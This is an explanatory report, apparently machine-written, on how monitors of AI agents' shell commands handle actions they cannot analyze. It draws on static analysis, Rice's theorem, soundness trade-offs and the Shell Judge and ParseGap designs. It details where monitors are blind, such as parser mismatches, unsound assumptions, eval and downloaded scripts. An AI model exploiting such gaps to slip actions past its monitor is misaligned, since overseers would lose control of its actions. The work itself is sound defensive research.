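# How monitors of AI agents should treat actions they cannot analyze: lessons from static program analysis

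## What an action monitor does, and why some actions cannot be analyzed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests. The model reads a task, then makes requests and receives their results until the task ends. Each request is an action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a call to a web service. An action's effects are whatever it changes or reveals, including files it writes or reads, programs it starts and data it sends. Because some effects are harmful, operators often use an action monitor, a component outside the agent that decides whether each action may run. The monitor applies a policy, which is a set of rules about effects. For example, a policy might permit writes inside a project directory and forbid them everywhere else.

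Computer security had action monitors long before AI agents, under the name of reference monitors. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) restates the classic conditions on them: nobody can tamper with the monitor, every relevant action passes through it, and people can review it. If these conditions hold, the paper's guarantees cover even an agent under an attacker's control, but only for the kinds of effect that the monitor's designers modelled.

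A monitor can refuse an action, escalate it to a more capable or more authorized reviewer, or allow it. *CARE* (2026), a monitor for shell commands, does all three. Fixed rules deny some commands and pass others, and a second language model judges the doubtful ones. If CARE cannot parse a command that contains a high-risk word, it denies the command by default.

### Predicting effects without running the code

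To apply a policy about effects, the monitor needs a prediction of them. Static analysis supplies one. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Static Program Analysis*, describe it as reasoning about what programs do without running them, and a program that does this is an analyzer. Take a single line of shell code:

`echo "done" > "$target"`

The line replaces the contents of a file with the word "done". The file's name is in the variable `target`, so the text of the line is the same whichever file it overwrites. If `target` holds `notes.txt`, the user loses an old note at worst. If it holds the path of the system's password file and the agent has permission to write to it, nobody can log in any more.

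What an analyzer can establish depends on the surrounding code. If an earlier line sets `target` to `notes.txt`, the action has only one possible effect, and the monitor can allow it. If an earlier line picks one of two names inside the project directory, the analyzer cannot tell which file will be written, but both writes are harmless, so the monitor can still allow the action with certainty. If the name comes from a remote server's reply, the target could be any file the agent can write to. The action is then opaque, meaning that the analyzer cannot bound its effects.

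*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives this a compact form. Write Eff(S, a) for the effects that action a really has when it runs on a machine in state S, and Req(a) for the set of effects that the monitor has verified as the ones a requests. The monitor sees only a simplified picture of S. Its decision is trustworthy if

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a),

that is, if nothing happens outside the set that the monitor examined. The set may contain effects that never occur, as with the two file names above.

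### Rice's theorem

No analyzer can do this perfectly for all programs. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved the underlying result for sets of numbers that a program can list. Programmers now usually state it as a result about behaviour. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether the program has that property.

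The proof idea is short. Imagine a perfect checker for the question "does this program ever write to the password file?" Now take any program M and build a new one, which first runs M in isolation, with M's own effects suppressed, and then writes to the password file. The new program performs that write exactly if M finishes. So the perfect checker would also reveal, for every M, whether M finishes or runs forever. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing had already shown that no program solves it: given any supposed solver, one can write a program that asks the solver about itself and then does the opposite. Password files play no special part here. For another property, replace the final write with some program that has the property. (If a program that runs forever and does nothing visible already has it, argue about the opposite property instead.)

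Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works this out for a gatekeeper that judges an AI assistant's programs. The hard case is a program that amounts to "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". One example searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, but it is safe to run if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

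The theorem rules out a checker that is always right, always answers, and accepts every program. It no longer applies if the checker gives up any one of these requirements. A checker may cover only a restricted class of programs, err in only one direction, or sometimes report that it does not know (the unknown verdict, discussed in its own section below). A checker can still give definite, correct answers for a great many programs, as Rice noted in the original paper: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For example, a program that has no write instruction and cannot start other programs writes nothing, and a quick look at its text proves this.

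Pérez-Acle enumerated all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a toy language with two registers. Methods that give a verdict only on conclusive evidence certified 98.2% of them for safety and were never wrong. He also drew 2.2 million longer programs at random. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one whose status he could establish. He concludes that the obstruction to analysis is rare in ordinary programs but certain in programs written to defeat the checker. Random toy programs are a poor stand-in for shell commands, so the percentages do not carry over, though the contrast between accidental and deliberate difficulty probably does.

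If a time limit stops every program after T steps, a checker can always find the answer by running the program in isolation for T steps and watching what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must run for roughly T steps on some programs. The proof adapts Turing's argument, using a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the verdict if it arrives in time. An analyzer that is faster than execution on every program must therefore sometimes abstain or be wrong.

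### Does predicting an agent amount to the halting problem?

Writers on agent security sometimes draw much broader conclusions from these results. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that agents with external memory and repeated tool use can carry out any computation. They conclude that predicting whether an agent will take a given sensitive action on an arbitrary input is equivalent to the halting problem. Their proof describes an agent instructed to simulate a machine M and to delete the root directory if and only if M halts, so a verifier that could judge every agent would solve the halting problem.

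This is correct as a theorem about arbitrary agents with unlimited memory and time, and a stronger result also holds. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) construct a single fixed agent, with one sufficiently powerful tool, for which no algorithm can decide which inputs lead the agent to run a dangerous program.

Real agents have limits, though. Their context windows are finite, stored values have a fixed size, and tools time out. Franco and Gershenson show that under all three limits the question becomes decidable, provided that a procedure can also recognize the dangerous programs. But the bounded problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for those. They also prove that a verifier that can only query the agent and observe its choices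 needs at least (B+1)^L + L − 1 queries in the worst case, where L is the number of entries in the window and B is the largest value an entry can take. With a window of 100 entries, each 0 or 1, that is already more than 10^30. The problem for a bounded agent is therefore not equivalent to the halting problem, but it is still infeasible in the worst case.

Shi and colleagues then make a weaker inference in the survey, that undecidability "renders risk pre-quantification impossible" and that static permissions cannot govern agents. Undecidability over all agents does not rule out quantifying in advance the risk of a particular agent, such as one whose only tool reads a calendar. An action monitor also doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. In the survey's construction, the monitor can refuse the request to delete the root directory when it arrives, without determining whether M halts.

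They anticipate part of this reply by pointing out that a harmless directory listing may prepare for a destructive deletion, which checking the current step alone cannot reveal. But a monitor that allows the listing still checks the deletion when the agent requests it. The objection does apply when each step is permissible by itself but the combination is harmful, as when an agent reads a confidential file and later sends a message. Rice's theorem becomes relevant to the monitor when a single action is itself a program, which is very common in a shell.

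In another of the survey's examples, an agent has permission to read email, which it could use to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Telling these uses apart requires knowing what the messages contain and what the agent does with them. Unlimited computing power would not help a monitor that lacks this information. Much of the opacity that monitors face in practice seems to come from missing information like this.

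### Where opacity comes from: the Unix shell

The Unix shell reads typed commands and starts other programs to carry them out. Agents often use it, but it is unusually hard to analyze statically. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) explains why, and argues that the difficulties are more tractable than their reputation suggests.

Some commands depend on values that exist only at run time. For example, an update script for the game platform Steam on Linux worked out its own directory, stored it in a variable, and later ran `rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*` to delete the old installation. If a user started the script in a way that left the directory out of its path, the variable ended up empty and the command became `rm -fr /*`, which deletes every file the user has permission to delete. Several users lost their files. The data in an upload may also be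 unknown until run time. *AgentTrust* (2026), another monitor, cannot determine from its rules alone whether an upload with the program `curl` is benign or catastrophic, because that depends on the contents of the stream.

However, code that depends on a run-time value can sometimes still be analyzed. Lazarek and colleagues compare two repairs of the Steam script. The first deletes only if the directory is not the root of the file system. The second contains a one-character mistake that makes it delete only if the directory is the root. ShellCheck, a widely used checker that matches patterns in the text, does not detect that the first repair is safe or that the second is certainly wrong. An analysis that tracks the variable's possible values can establish both without the actual value.

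Shell scripts are also hard to analyze because most of their work happens inside external programs such as `rm`, `grep` or some company's installer, which have many authors and languages and often come only as compiled files. To predict a script's effects, the analyzer needs a specification of each command that states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. Lazarek and colleagues propose to have a language model extract the permitted options from the manual, run the command with many combinations of options in test environments, and record what it does. This would produce specifications for commands that now have none, but they would be based only on the cases tested, so a rare option or an unusual file could still have an effect they don't include.

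Even a fully specified command can act differently on two machines. A path may be a link to somewhere else, the same command name may start a different program, and a script written on a Mac may not work correctly on a Linux server. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* describes a tool whose implementation changed after it was approved, so calling it does more than its name suggests. The state S can also change between the monitor's check and execution.

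In other cases the code does not exist yet when the monitor must decide. Software vendors often tell users to install a product with a line such as `curl sw.com/up.sh | sh`, which downloads a script and runs it at once, so the monitor sees only the script's address. Approving an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, has a similar result. Franco and Gershenson observe that the dangerous program then arrives as data for an approved tool. Agents make such cases common. Barke and Murali (2026) write in *Agents as Software* that an agent may revise its plans, instructions and code as it works, so the object of analysis is not necessarily fixed before execution.

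*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared the code printed in 40 skills with the commands that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 issued while following them. A skill is a document of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. In one run of 93 commands, 3.2% matched the document word for word, 60.2% recombined its material, and 36.6% belonged to a class of command that the document did not contain. In a run over 39 of the skills, all 50 commands whose class was missing from the document were in a catch-all class for generic shell execution, so coarse classification may account for part of the mismatch. The result is evidence against scanning documents in advance. A monitor that reads each command as the agent issues it avoids this problem unless the command fetches or generates code of its own.

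Finally, an analyzer that has all the information it needs may still run out of time. A script with thirty independent if-statements in a row has 2^30 paths, more than a billion, even without loops. Lazarek and colleagues regard this growth as the central challenge in tracking file-system state for scripts of realistic size. An analyzer can merge paths into coarser descriptions, as in abstract interpretation, or stop at its deadline without a result.

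### False alarms, misses and the two meanings of "sound"

A monitor must respond even to an action it cannot analyze, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a harmless action that the monitor blocks or flags. A miss is a harmful action that it allows. For example, if a monitor refuses every write to a file named by an unresolved variable, it will block a lot of harmless note-taking. If it allows all of these writes, it will eventually allow one to the password file. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor at the boundary between agent and operating system, states that any monitor limited to permitting or refusing actions must lean towards refusing legitimate work or towards allowing attacks. Part of the reason is again that the monitor lacks information, since whether an effect is authorized often depends on where data came from and what the user intended.

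The literature describes these errors with the words "sound" and "complete", but the two words swap meanings between research communities. Smaragdakis's *From Soundiness to Soundness* traces the confusion to a definition that everyone shares, under which an analysis is sound if everything it claims is true, and complete if it claims everything that is true. The meanings swap because analyses make different claims. A verifier claims that a program is safe, while a bug finder claims that it is faulty. For actions, the definitions are as follows.

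| Kind of analysis | Its claim | Sound means | Complete means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | "This action is safe" | No misses | No false alarms |
| Bug finder | "This action is harmful" | No false alarms | No misses |

Both rows can describe the same tool. If a verifier passes only safe actions, it withholds approval from every harmful one, so treating each missing approval as a warning makes it a complete bug finder. In the summary of a 2016 talk at SPLASH, a programming conference, Smaragdakis noted that researchers who analyze code without running it mostly use "sound" to mean "catches all bugs", while those who test running programs mostly use it to mean "warns only of true bugs".

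From here on, this report uses "sound" in the verifier's sense, to describe the analyzer's prediction. An analysis is sound if its prediction includes every effect the action could have, under stated assumptions. Instead of the technical term "complete", the report uses "precision", which is a matter of degree. A prediction is more precise when it includes fewer impossible effects. A monitor with a sound analyzer can still miss harmful actions, because the policy may permit an effect that turns out to be harmful.

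## Sound over-approximation: covering everything an action could do

Rice's theorem implies that no general method can find the exact effects of every action in advance. A sound analyzer therefore computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every effect the action could have and perhaps some it could not. The monitor can allow the action if the policy permits everything in the set, as with the two file names in the previous section.

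The general theory of such predictions is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, a report by Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, describes sound analysis as indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems but little used in desktop and web software. Agents' shell commands are much more like desktop and web software than embedded systems.

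### Abstract interpretation

When a program runs, each variable holds a concrete value, such as the number 4 or the file name `notes.txt`. Abstract interpretation analyzes the program using abstract values, each of which stands for a set of concrete ones. For example, the interval [1, 5] stands for the whole numbers from 1 to 5. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the idea to the scripts that agents run, using intervals for numbers and text patterns for file paths and network hosts.

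Write γ(a) for the set of concrete values that the abstract value a stands for, so that γ([1, 5]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Each operation f in the language then needs an abstract counterpart f#, and the counterpart is sound if, for every a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

An abstract operation is sound if its result covers every outcome the real operation could produce from the values its input covers. For the operation "add one", an abstract version that turns [1, 5] into [2, 6] is sound and as precise as possible. One that returns [0, 100] is also sound, but less precise. One that returns [2, 5] is unsound because it leaves out 6, the result of 5 + 1. If every operation is sound, the prediction for the whole program is sound too, because each step starts from a set that covers everything the previous step could have produced.

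A program can reach the same line by several routes, for instance after an if-statement. The analyzer then combines the abstract values from those routes into their join, a single value that covers them all. The join of [1, 1] and [5, 5] is [1, 5], the smallest interval that contains both.

The largest abstract value, called top and written ⊤, stands for every possible value. For effects, Metere describes it as "effect could be anything". An analyzer can always fall back on ⊤ without becoming unsound.

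### A small program, step by step

The script below picks a number, raises it three times and uses the result in a file name.

```
1  n=1
2  if [ -f old.txt ]; then n=5; fi
3  for f in a b c; do
4      n=$((n + 1))
5  done
6  echo "done" > "part$n.txt"
```

If the file `old.txt` exists, n ends at 8, and otherwise it ends at 4. The script therefore writes either `part8.txt` or `part4.txt`. A simple analyzer that tracks n as an interval arrives at something much wider:

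| Point in the script | Values n can really have | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| After line 1 | 1 | [1, 1] |
| After line 2 | 1 or 5 | [1, 5] |
| Before line 4, on any pass | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 or 7 | [1, ∞) |
| After the loop | 4 or 8 | [1, ∞) |

The analyzer cannot determine whether `old.txt` exists, so after line 2 it joins the two possibilities. The result includes 2, 3 and 4, which are values n cannot have at that point.

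The loop loses much more. The analyzer needs one interval that is correct at the start of every pass. It begins with [1, 5]. One pass turns this into [2, 6], and the join of the two is [1, 6]. Further passes give [1, 7], [1, 8], and so on. A simple analyzer doesn't count the items in the list on line 3, so nothing stops the growth. The Cousots' remedy, widening, is to replace a bound with infinity when it keeps moving. The new interval is a guess, so the analyzer then checks it. Adding one to [1, ∞) gives [2, ∞), which [1, ∞) already covers, so the interval is correct however many passes there are.

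For line 6, the analyzer predicts that the script writes some file `partN.txt`, where N is at least 1. The prediction is sound because it includes both `part4.txt` and `part8.txt`, but it also includes infinitely many files that the script will never write. The monitor can still allow the script if the policy permits writes anywhere in the current directory and none of these names is a link to somewhere else. But if the policy protects `part9.txt`, the monitor raises a false alarm.

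A better analyzer could go through the loop body three times, once for each item, and get [4, 8]. If it also used sets of numbers instead of intervals, it would get exactly {4, 8}. But this takes more time and doesn't work for a loop over an unknown number of files. In a talk that Ferrara and colleagues summarize, Patrick Cousot listed widening and the lack of precise specifications for libraries among the problems that the field has hardly solved in fifty years.

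If line 1 read n from a remote server's reply and the script had no loop, n would be ⊤ whether the monitor used intervals or sets, and the action would be opaque, like the write to an unknown target in the previous section.

### The same condition for an action monitor

The condition from the previous section, Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a), is this soundness condition applied to a whole action: the real effects must lie within those that the monitor has checked. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* puts it in a longer chain. If P is the set of effects that the agent may currently produce, the monitor admits the action only if Req(a) ⊆ P, and then

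Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P.

The monitor can test the right-hand inclusion because it has both sets. The analyzer's designers have to ensure that the left-hand inclusion holds for every state that fits what the monitor can observe, since the monitor cannot test it without already knowing Eff(S, a), the set it has to predict.

The paper also considers everything that an agent could bring about through any sequence of permitted actions. If those actions include shell commands, nobody can compute this set exactly in general, so a deployed system has to use a larger one and will sometimes withdraw permission needlessly. Using a set that is too small is far worse. In a case the paper constructs, the monitor has outdated information about the agent's tools, and the number of forbidden effects has no limit even though the monitor applies its rules correctly. Strengthening the paper's other assumptions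 does not fix this.

These results assume that the condition holds, but don't show how to build an analyzer that meets it. Metere proposes computing a set of effects for each script in a skill that includes all the real ones, then comparing this set with the capabilities the skill declares. He describes the effects of scripts in mainstream languages as finite and computable with existing tools. By Rice's theorem, this can be true only of an over-approximation, which is hard to keep small enough to be useful.

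### A worked case: the Shell Judge

LM Studio makes software for running language models, and Bionic is its agent. *How Auto Review works in Bionic* (LM Studio, 2026) describes the Shell Judge, an analyzer that approves shell commands without using a language model. If the Shell Judge cannot establish that a command is safe, the command goes to a reviewer that uses a language model.

The Shell Judge first parses the command into a syntax tree, which records where each command, argument and assignment begins and ends. Simple text patterns would not be enough, because shell commands can contain other commands to any depth. The Shell Judge uses an existing parser library for sh, bash and zsh, and calls PowerShell's own parser for PowerShell, which Bionic may use on Windows.

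The Shell Judge then extracts what LM Studio calls the command's capabilities, which answer the question "In the worst-case scenario, what can this shell command do?" They include every program that might start, even inside a nested command, with its possible arguments, and every file the shell itself might read or write. If the tree contains any structure the extractor does not recognize, the Shell Judge reports an unknown and does not approve the command.

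For each variable, the extractor collects all the values it could have. It never assumes that an assignment took place, so it joins the new value with the earlier one, keeping both in the set. To prevent the sets from growing exponentially, it tracks at most 1,000 alternatives. A file name built from ten variables with two possible values each already exceeds this limit, with 2^10 = 1,024 alternatives. An analyzer that reaches such a limit stays sound only if it then treats the variable as ⊤, because any alternative it dropped might be the value that occurs.

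If a loop assigns a variable repeatedly, the Shell Judge marks the variable as "full dynamic", its version of ⊤, with no intermediate step such as [1, ∞). In the script above, n would become fully dynamic, and the harmless write to `part4.txt` would presumably go to the reviewer. This treatment of loops is crude but sound, and it means the developers don't have to design a widening for strings.

LM Studio also has the Shell Judge reject some features without further analysis. It rejects setting an environment variable for a program, because many such variables change what the program does, and some make it start other programs. The developers made no exceptions for harmless variables because they found in their data that agents rarely set any. An ordinary assignment can have the same effect if the name already belongs to an environment variable, such as `PATH`, which determines where the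 shell looks for programs. The verdict on a command therefore depends partly on the environment where it will run. The Shell Judge also rejects a change of directory that it cannot follow, such as one to a directory whose name is read from a file, because every later relative path could refer to a different place.

Even `echo`, which only prints its arguments, can reveal the names of files in a private directory. If an unquoted variable contains a wildcard pattern, the shell replaces the pattern with the names of all matching files before `echo` starts. The Shell Judge therefore approves an `echo` command with an unquoted variable only if it can determine all the variable's possible values.

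Finally, the Shell Judge compares the capabilities with a long list of rules for known programs. The rule for `cat`, which prints files, lists the options that don't affect safety and requires that the agent be allowed to read each file. It accepts `cat notes.txt` and rejects `cat /etc/passwd`. Some programs are safe only with a particular option. For example, `node` on its own can run arbitrary JavaScript, but `node --version` prints a version number, so one rule for `node` requires the version option.

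### From `git merge-base` to a verdict

LM Studio follows one command through the whole process. It uses the version-control program git, which stores successive states of a project as commits.

```
base=$(git merge-base HEAD main)
git diff $base > changes.patch
```

The first line uses git to find the most recent commit that the current branch shares with the main branch, and stores its identifier in `base`. The second line writes the differences between that commit and the project's files to `changes.patch`. According to LM Studio, frontier models use this pattern very often.

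The extractor finds two programs that may run, `git merge-base` and `git diff`, and one file that the shell will write, `changes.patch`. It finds no unknowns. The argument of `git diff` may be the output of `git merge-base`, or it may be empty, because `base` remains empty if the first command fails.

`git diff` normally just displays differences, but it has an option that writes its output to a file of the caller's choice. If `base` could contain any text, it could contain that option with the path of a sensitive file, and quoting the variable would not prevent this. The Shell Judge therefore has to establish something about the output of `git merge-base` without running the command.

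The rules supply this knowledge. The rule for `git merge-base` specifies that the output is a commit hash, the string of letters and digits that identifies a commit. The rule for `git diff` accepts an argument that is known to be a commit hash. In abstract interpretation, "commit hash" is an abstract value. It stands for far more strings than the 1,000 alternatives that the extractor could list, and none of them is a command-line option. The analyzer can therefore apply the `git diff` rule without knowing which commit `git merge-base` will name.

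With the empty alternative, the command is a plain `git diff`, which is also safe. The write to `changes.patch` stays within the project. Every alternative passes, so the Shell Judge approves the command.

A longer version of the command adds the line `range=$base...HEAD` and passes `range` to `git diff`. The variable now has three possible values. It is empty if the assignment does not run, and otherwise contains `...HEAD`, either alone or after a commit hash. The Shell Judge approves this version too.

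The precision here comes almost entirely from one handwritten fact about git, the description of what `git merge-base` prints. If the rule for that command did not include it, the output would be ⊤ and both versions would go to the reviewer.

### What the prediction takes for granted

That fact is also an assumption. If some program named `git` printed something else, the verdict would be worthless. Soundness is always relative to assumptions of this kind, and LM Studio declares several:

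- Each program is what its name suggests, so that `git` really is git. The developers consider it unrealistic to inspect every program file.
- Nobody has configured the software maliciously. For example, git can call an external program to compare files, and the Shell Judge offers no protection if that program is malware.
- Programs may always use the system's temporary directories, and the Shell Judge does not model what they do there.
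- Programs may read their own configuration files, even outside the directories that the agent may read.

The assumptions about temporary directories and configuration files narrow the set of effects that the analysis covers. They do little damage if nothing valuable is in those places. The assumptions about programs and their configuration are riskier because they can become false while the agent works. An agent that edits files may also be able to edit configuration, so the policy has to protect configuration files to keep the assumption true.

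The prediction also depends on the rules being correct. Each rule is a claim about how a program behaves with certain options, and a single wrong claim can make the prediction leave out something the action could do. LM Studio had 11,651 tests for the Shell Judge in August 2026. Such tests can expose wrong rules, but they cannot prove that the remaining ones are right.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) has the same dependence. It proves that if its analyzer, SkillFortify, finds no violation in a skill, then no run of the skill accesses anything beyond its declared capabilities. But the analysis relies on a catalogue of modelled behaviours that the paper calls "necessarily partial", so the guarantee may not hold for behaviours the catalogue omits. Skills that build network addresses or shell commands as they run may need another kind of analysis.

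If an analyzer treats behaviour outside its catalogue as harmless, every gap in the catalogue could cause it to miss something harmful. The Shell Judge does not approve a program for which it has no rule, so its gaps lead to false alarms instead. This is probably the most important design decision in the tool, since nobody will ever write rules for every program that an agent might call.

### Reading the command exactly as the shell does

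The prediction also depends on the analyzer and the shell interpreting the command the same way, which is easy to overlook. The analyzer works from a syntax tree, but the shell receives the original text and interprets it again. If the two interpretations differ, a prediction that is sound for the syntax tree may not cover what the shell does.

Small differences between shells can change what a command does. Suppose the variable `f` contains `old notes.txt` and the command is `rm $f`. By default, bash splits the value at the space and deletes two files, `old` and `notes.txt`, while zsh deletes the single file `old notes.txt`. An analyzer that applied zsh's convention to a command run by bash would predict the wrong deletion. Similarly, `cat` in PowerShell refers to a built-in command that works differently. LM Studio therefore records which shells each rule applies to.

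Programs also have their own conventions for reading arguments. The file-listing program `ls` treats `-la` the same as `-l -a`, but the TypeScript compiler `tsc` accepts `-v -h` and rejects `-vh`. Knowing where each argument begins and ends is not enough, so the Shell Judge separately models how each program reads its arguments.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared how the checkers of eight production coding agents interpret commands with what those commands actually do. Li ran each command through a checker and, separately, through Bash in an isolated container, and recorded which programs started and which files changed. Every checker allowed some commands whose effects violated the policy. In all eight agents, the checker interprets the command text and then passes the same text to a shell.

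Li's tool ShellPlan removes the second interpretation. It accepts only a strict subset of Bash, translates the command once into a plan, checks the plan, and starts the programs directly from it without a shell. Li proves that ShellPlan runs only what it has approved. He also proves a limit on the programs and files that an approved plan can touch, again under stated assumptions about the programs. Because ShellPlan replaces the shell, a plan might not do what Bash would have done. On commands from one set of real coding tasks, ShellPlan's results matched Bash's byte for byte in all 343 cases that Li compared, although he found two mismatches elsewhere.

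The restriction reduced the number of harmless tasks that ten models completed, from 93 of 100 without any guard to 74 with ShellPlan. Most of the losses were among the smaller models. Six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks under ShellPlan, so capable agents can apparently do ordinary work within the subset, at least on tasks like these.

### The price of covering everything

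An analyzer that returns ⊤ for every action is sound but useless. Its predictions contain every effect, including the forbidden ones, so the monitor can't allow any action. With less extreme imprecision, the monitor still blocks actions unnecessarily, but fewer of them. An impossible effect in a prediction causes a false alarm only if the policy forbids that effect and permits everything the action could actually do.

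*Abstract Interpretation*, an online introduction to the theory, explains that no tool can avoid false alarms for all programs, but that industry uses analyzers that produce very few or none for particular families of programs and properties. The best-known example is Astrée, which checks flight-control software for the Airbus A380 for run-time errors. Its developers could adapt the abstract values to one kind of carefully written program, whereas an agent's monitor has to deal with whatever commands the agent produces.

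Sound over-approximation is especially hard to use on shell scripts. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues point out in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* that almost any script does something dangerous in a strange enough environment. For example, the Steam update script from the previous section could empty `/home`, where users keep their files, if somebody started it in just the wrong way. An analyzer that considered every such possibility would warn about the great majority of practical uses of `rm`, so Lazarek and colleagues do not attempt a sound analysis of whole scripts. ABash, an earlier analyzer for Bash scripts, uses abstract interpretation but also does not guarantee soundness. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) attributes this to how dynamic the shell language is, and adds that ABash still found bugs in open-source projects.

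The Shell Judge avoids some of this difficulty by assuming a normal environment and by analyzing commands when the agent issues them, since the current directory and environment variables are known at that point. In LM Studio's article, a developer reports that it can automatically approve up to 82% of the commands their own agent runs, but calls the figure "anecdotal". The rate for other users could well be lower, because the figure comes from one person's work and the team extends the rules as it meets new commands. The figure also doesn't measure how often the Shell Judge approves commands it shouldn't.

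Even at that rate, at least 18% of the commands need another decision. Most of them are probably harmless because they come from ordinary development work, so they would be false alarms by the Shell Judge. The developers can reduce the number of false alarms by writing more rules, and a correct rule adds no misses. But each new rule relies on a claim about how some program behaves, and the whole analysis is sound only if that claim is correct.

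## Practical analyzers that are unsound on purpose

Most analyzers that programmers use every day leave some possible effects out of their predictions by design. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015), a short manifesto by ten researchers from academia and industry, defends this practice. The researchers knew of no realistic whole-program analyzer that didn't make unsound choices on purpose. Their claim excludes modular analyses, such as type checkers, which examine each part of a program separately.

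The manifesto's word for the typical tool is "soundy". A soundy analyzer covers every possible behaviour for most of a language, but deliberately leaves out some behaviour of a few features that experts know to be difficult. The manifesto gives these examples, among others:

| Language | Features that analyzers often skip | What they can miss as a result |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | Pointer arithmetic, jumps out of the middle of a function | Arbitrary changes to the program's memory |
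| Java and C# | Reflection, which lets a program choose what to call by a name it computes while running | Much of the program's code |
| JavaScript | `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code | Code that runs, and the data it passes on |

The shell also has an `eval`, and it shows why treating such features soundly loses so much precision. Suppose a script contains `eval "$x"` and the analyzer can't determine the value of `x`. The text could be any code, so it could change every variable, redefine commands and move to another directory. A sound analyzer has to replace everything it had inferred about the script's state with ⊤, and most of the commands after that line become opaque too.

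Even a single assignment can make an analyzer's results much less precise. *Varieties of Static Analyzers*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, gives the example of the C statement `*p = 42`, which writes 42 to whatever location `p` points to. If the analyzer can determine only that `p` points to one of 1,000 variables, it must assume that any of them may now hold 42. If it had already established that 900 of them lie between 0 and 1, it must discard those bounds. This imprecision also slows the analysis, because the analyzer has to follow up all the impossible cases. An analyzer may therefore treat `eval`, which runs text as code, as doing nothing unless it can work out the text in advance.

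Livshits and colleagues accept these compromises but object to how researchers report them. Papers often mention the skipped features in passing or not at all, so readers from other fields conclude that the analysis is sound. They ask researchers to name what they skip, explain the consequences and measure them, for instance by comparing the analyzer's results with how programs behave when run. Naming the feature is not enough. For example, an analysis that is "sound except for `eval`" may be sound for hardly any large JavaScript programs, because very few of them avoid `eval` entirely.

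### When a single miss is too expensive

The manifesto counts security analyses among the applications that can tolerate unsoundness. Cousot and colleagues, who developed the flight-control analyzer Astrée, however, consider unsound tools unreliable, because a tool may stop finding bugs of some kind while many remain. They recognize the motive for unsoundness, since a false alarm rate of only 1% in a million-line program leaves 10,000 warnings to examine by hand. But every shortcut that avoids this work also makes the tool miss bugs. For example, a tool that follows only the beginning of each execution cannot find an overflow that builds up from tiny rounding errors over days of operation.

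Astrée takes none of these shortcuts, but it analyzes a restricted style of C program that doesn't use recursion, call libraries or request memory while running. It also relies on a configuration file for the ranges of some inputs, and its results hold only if that file is correct.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested tools' claims of soundness. *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black, 2019) sets three conditions. The tool's makers must claim that it is sound, it must give a finding for at least 75% of the places to be judged, and every finding must be correct. Black and Walia (2020), in their report of the same title, concluded that Astrée and Frama-C with its Eva plug-in both passed. The tools' output also exposed thousands of mistakes in the official list of errors in the test programs. Sound analysis of a mainstream language is therefore possible,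 at least for suitable programs and with stated assumptions.

Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, treat the dispute as a trade-off that designers have to make between missed bugs, computing time and the user's time. The right balance depends on the application. They expected unsound tools to come first in almost every area, with sound ones following where soundness takes little extra computing or user time, or where one missed bug could be catastrophic. They also expected most sound tools to need some extra information from users, because a small amount can turn an undecidable problem into an easy one. The Shell Judge's handwritten fact about `git merge-base` has a similar effect.

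When an action monitor misses a harmful action, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. The damage is small if the agent works in a disposable copy of a project, but it may be catastrophic if the agent has access to a company's only customer database.

### How much do the gaps matter?

Two studies have measured the gaps in practical analyzers, and they give very different impressions. Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, examined Clousot, a commercial analyzer for C# and related languages that uses abstract interpretation. Over two years they compiled a list of its unsound assumptions from publications, tests and discussions with its designers. For example, Clousot assumes that numbers never become too large for their type and wrap around, and it often assumes that two variables don't refer to the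 same object. They then took six open-source projects, inserted a check wherever Clousot made one of 11 kinds of assumption, and ran the projects' test suites to see which assumptions failed.

Clousot analyzed 978 methods, which are named procedures in C# programs. In 326 of them, or 33%, it made none of these assumptions, so Christakis and colleagues count its analysis of them as sound. Many of those 326 only read or set a value. The tests reached assumptions in 396 of the remaining methods. At least one assumption failed in 2% to 26% of the methods reached, depending on the project. Christakis and colleagues inspected the code around all 70 failed assumptions and found no error that Clousot had missed because of them.

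Most of the failures were harmless. In a password-hashing library, numbers wrapped around more than 100 million times, but always in the same loop, where the programmers apparently expected it. In other projects, the program never used the value Clousot was wrong about.

All the test suites passed, so the developers had already fixed whatever errors their tests could find. The inspection went further and considered every path through each affected method. A more serious limitation is that the study did not check seven other sources of unsoundness in Clousot, including reflection, the manifesto's main example for C#.

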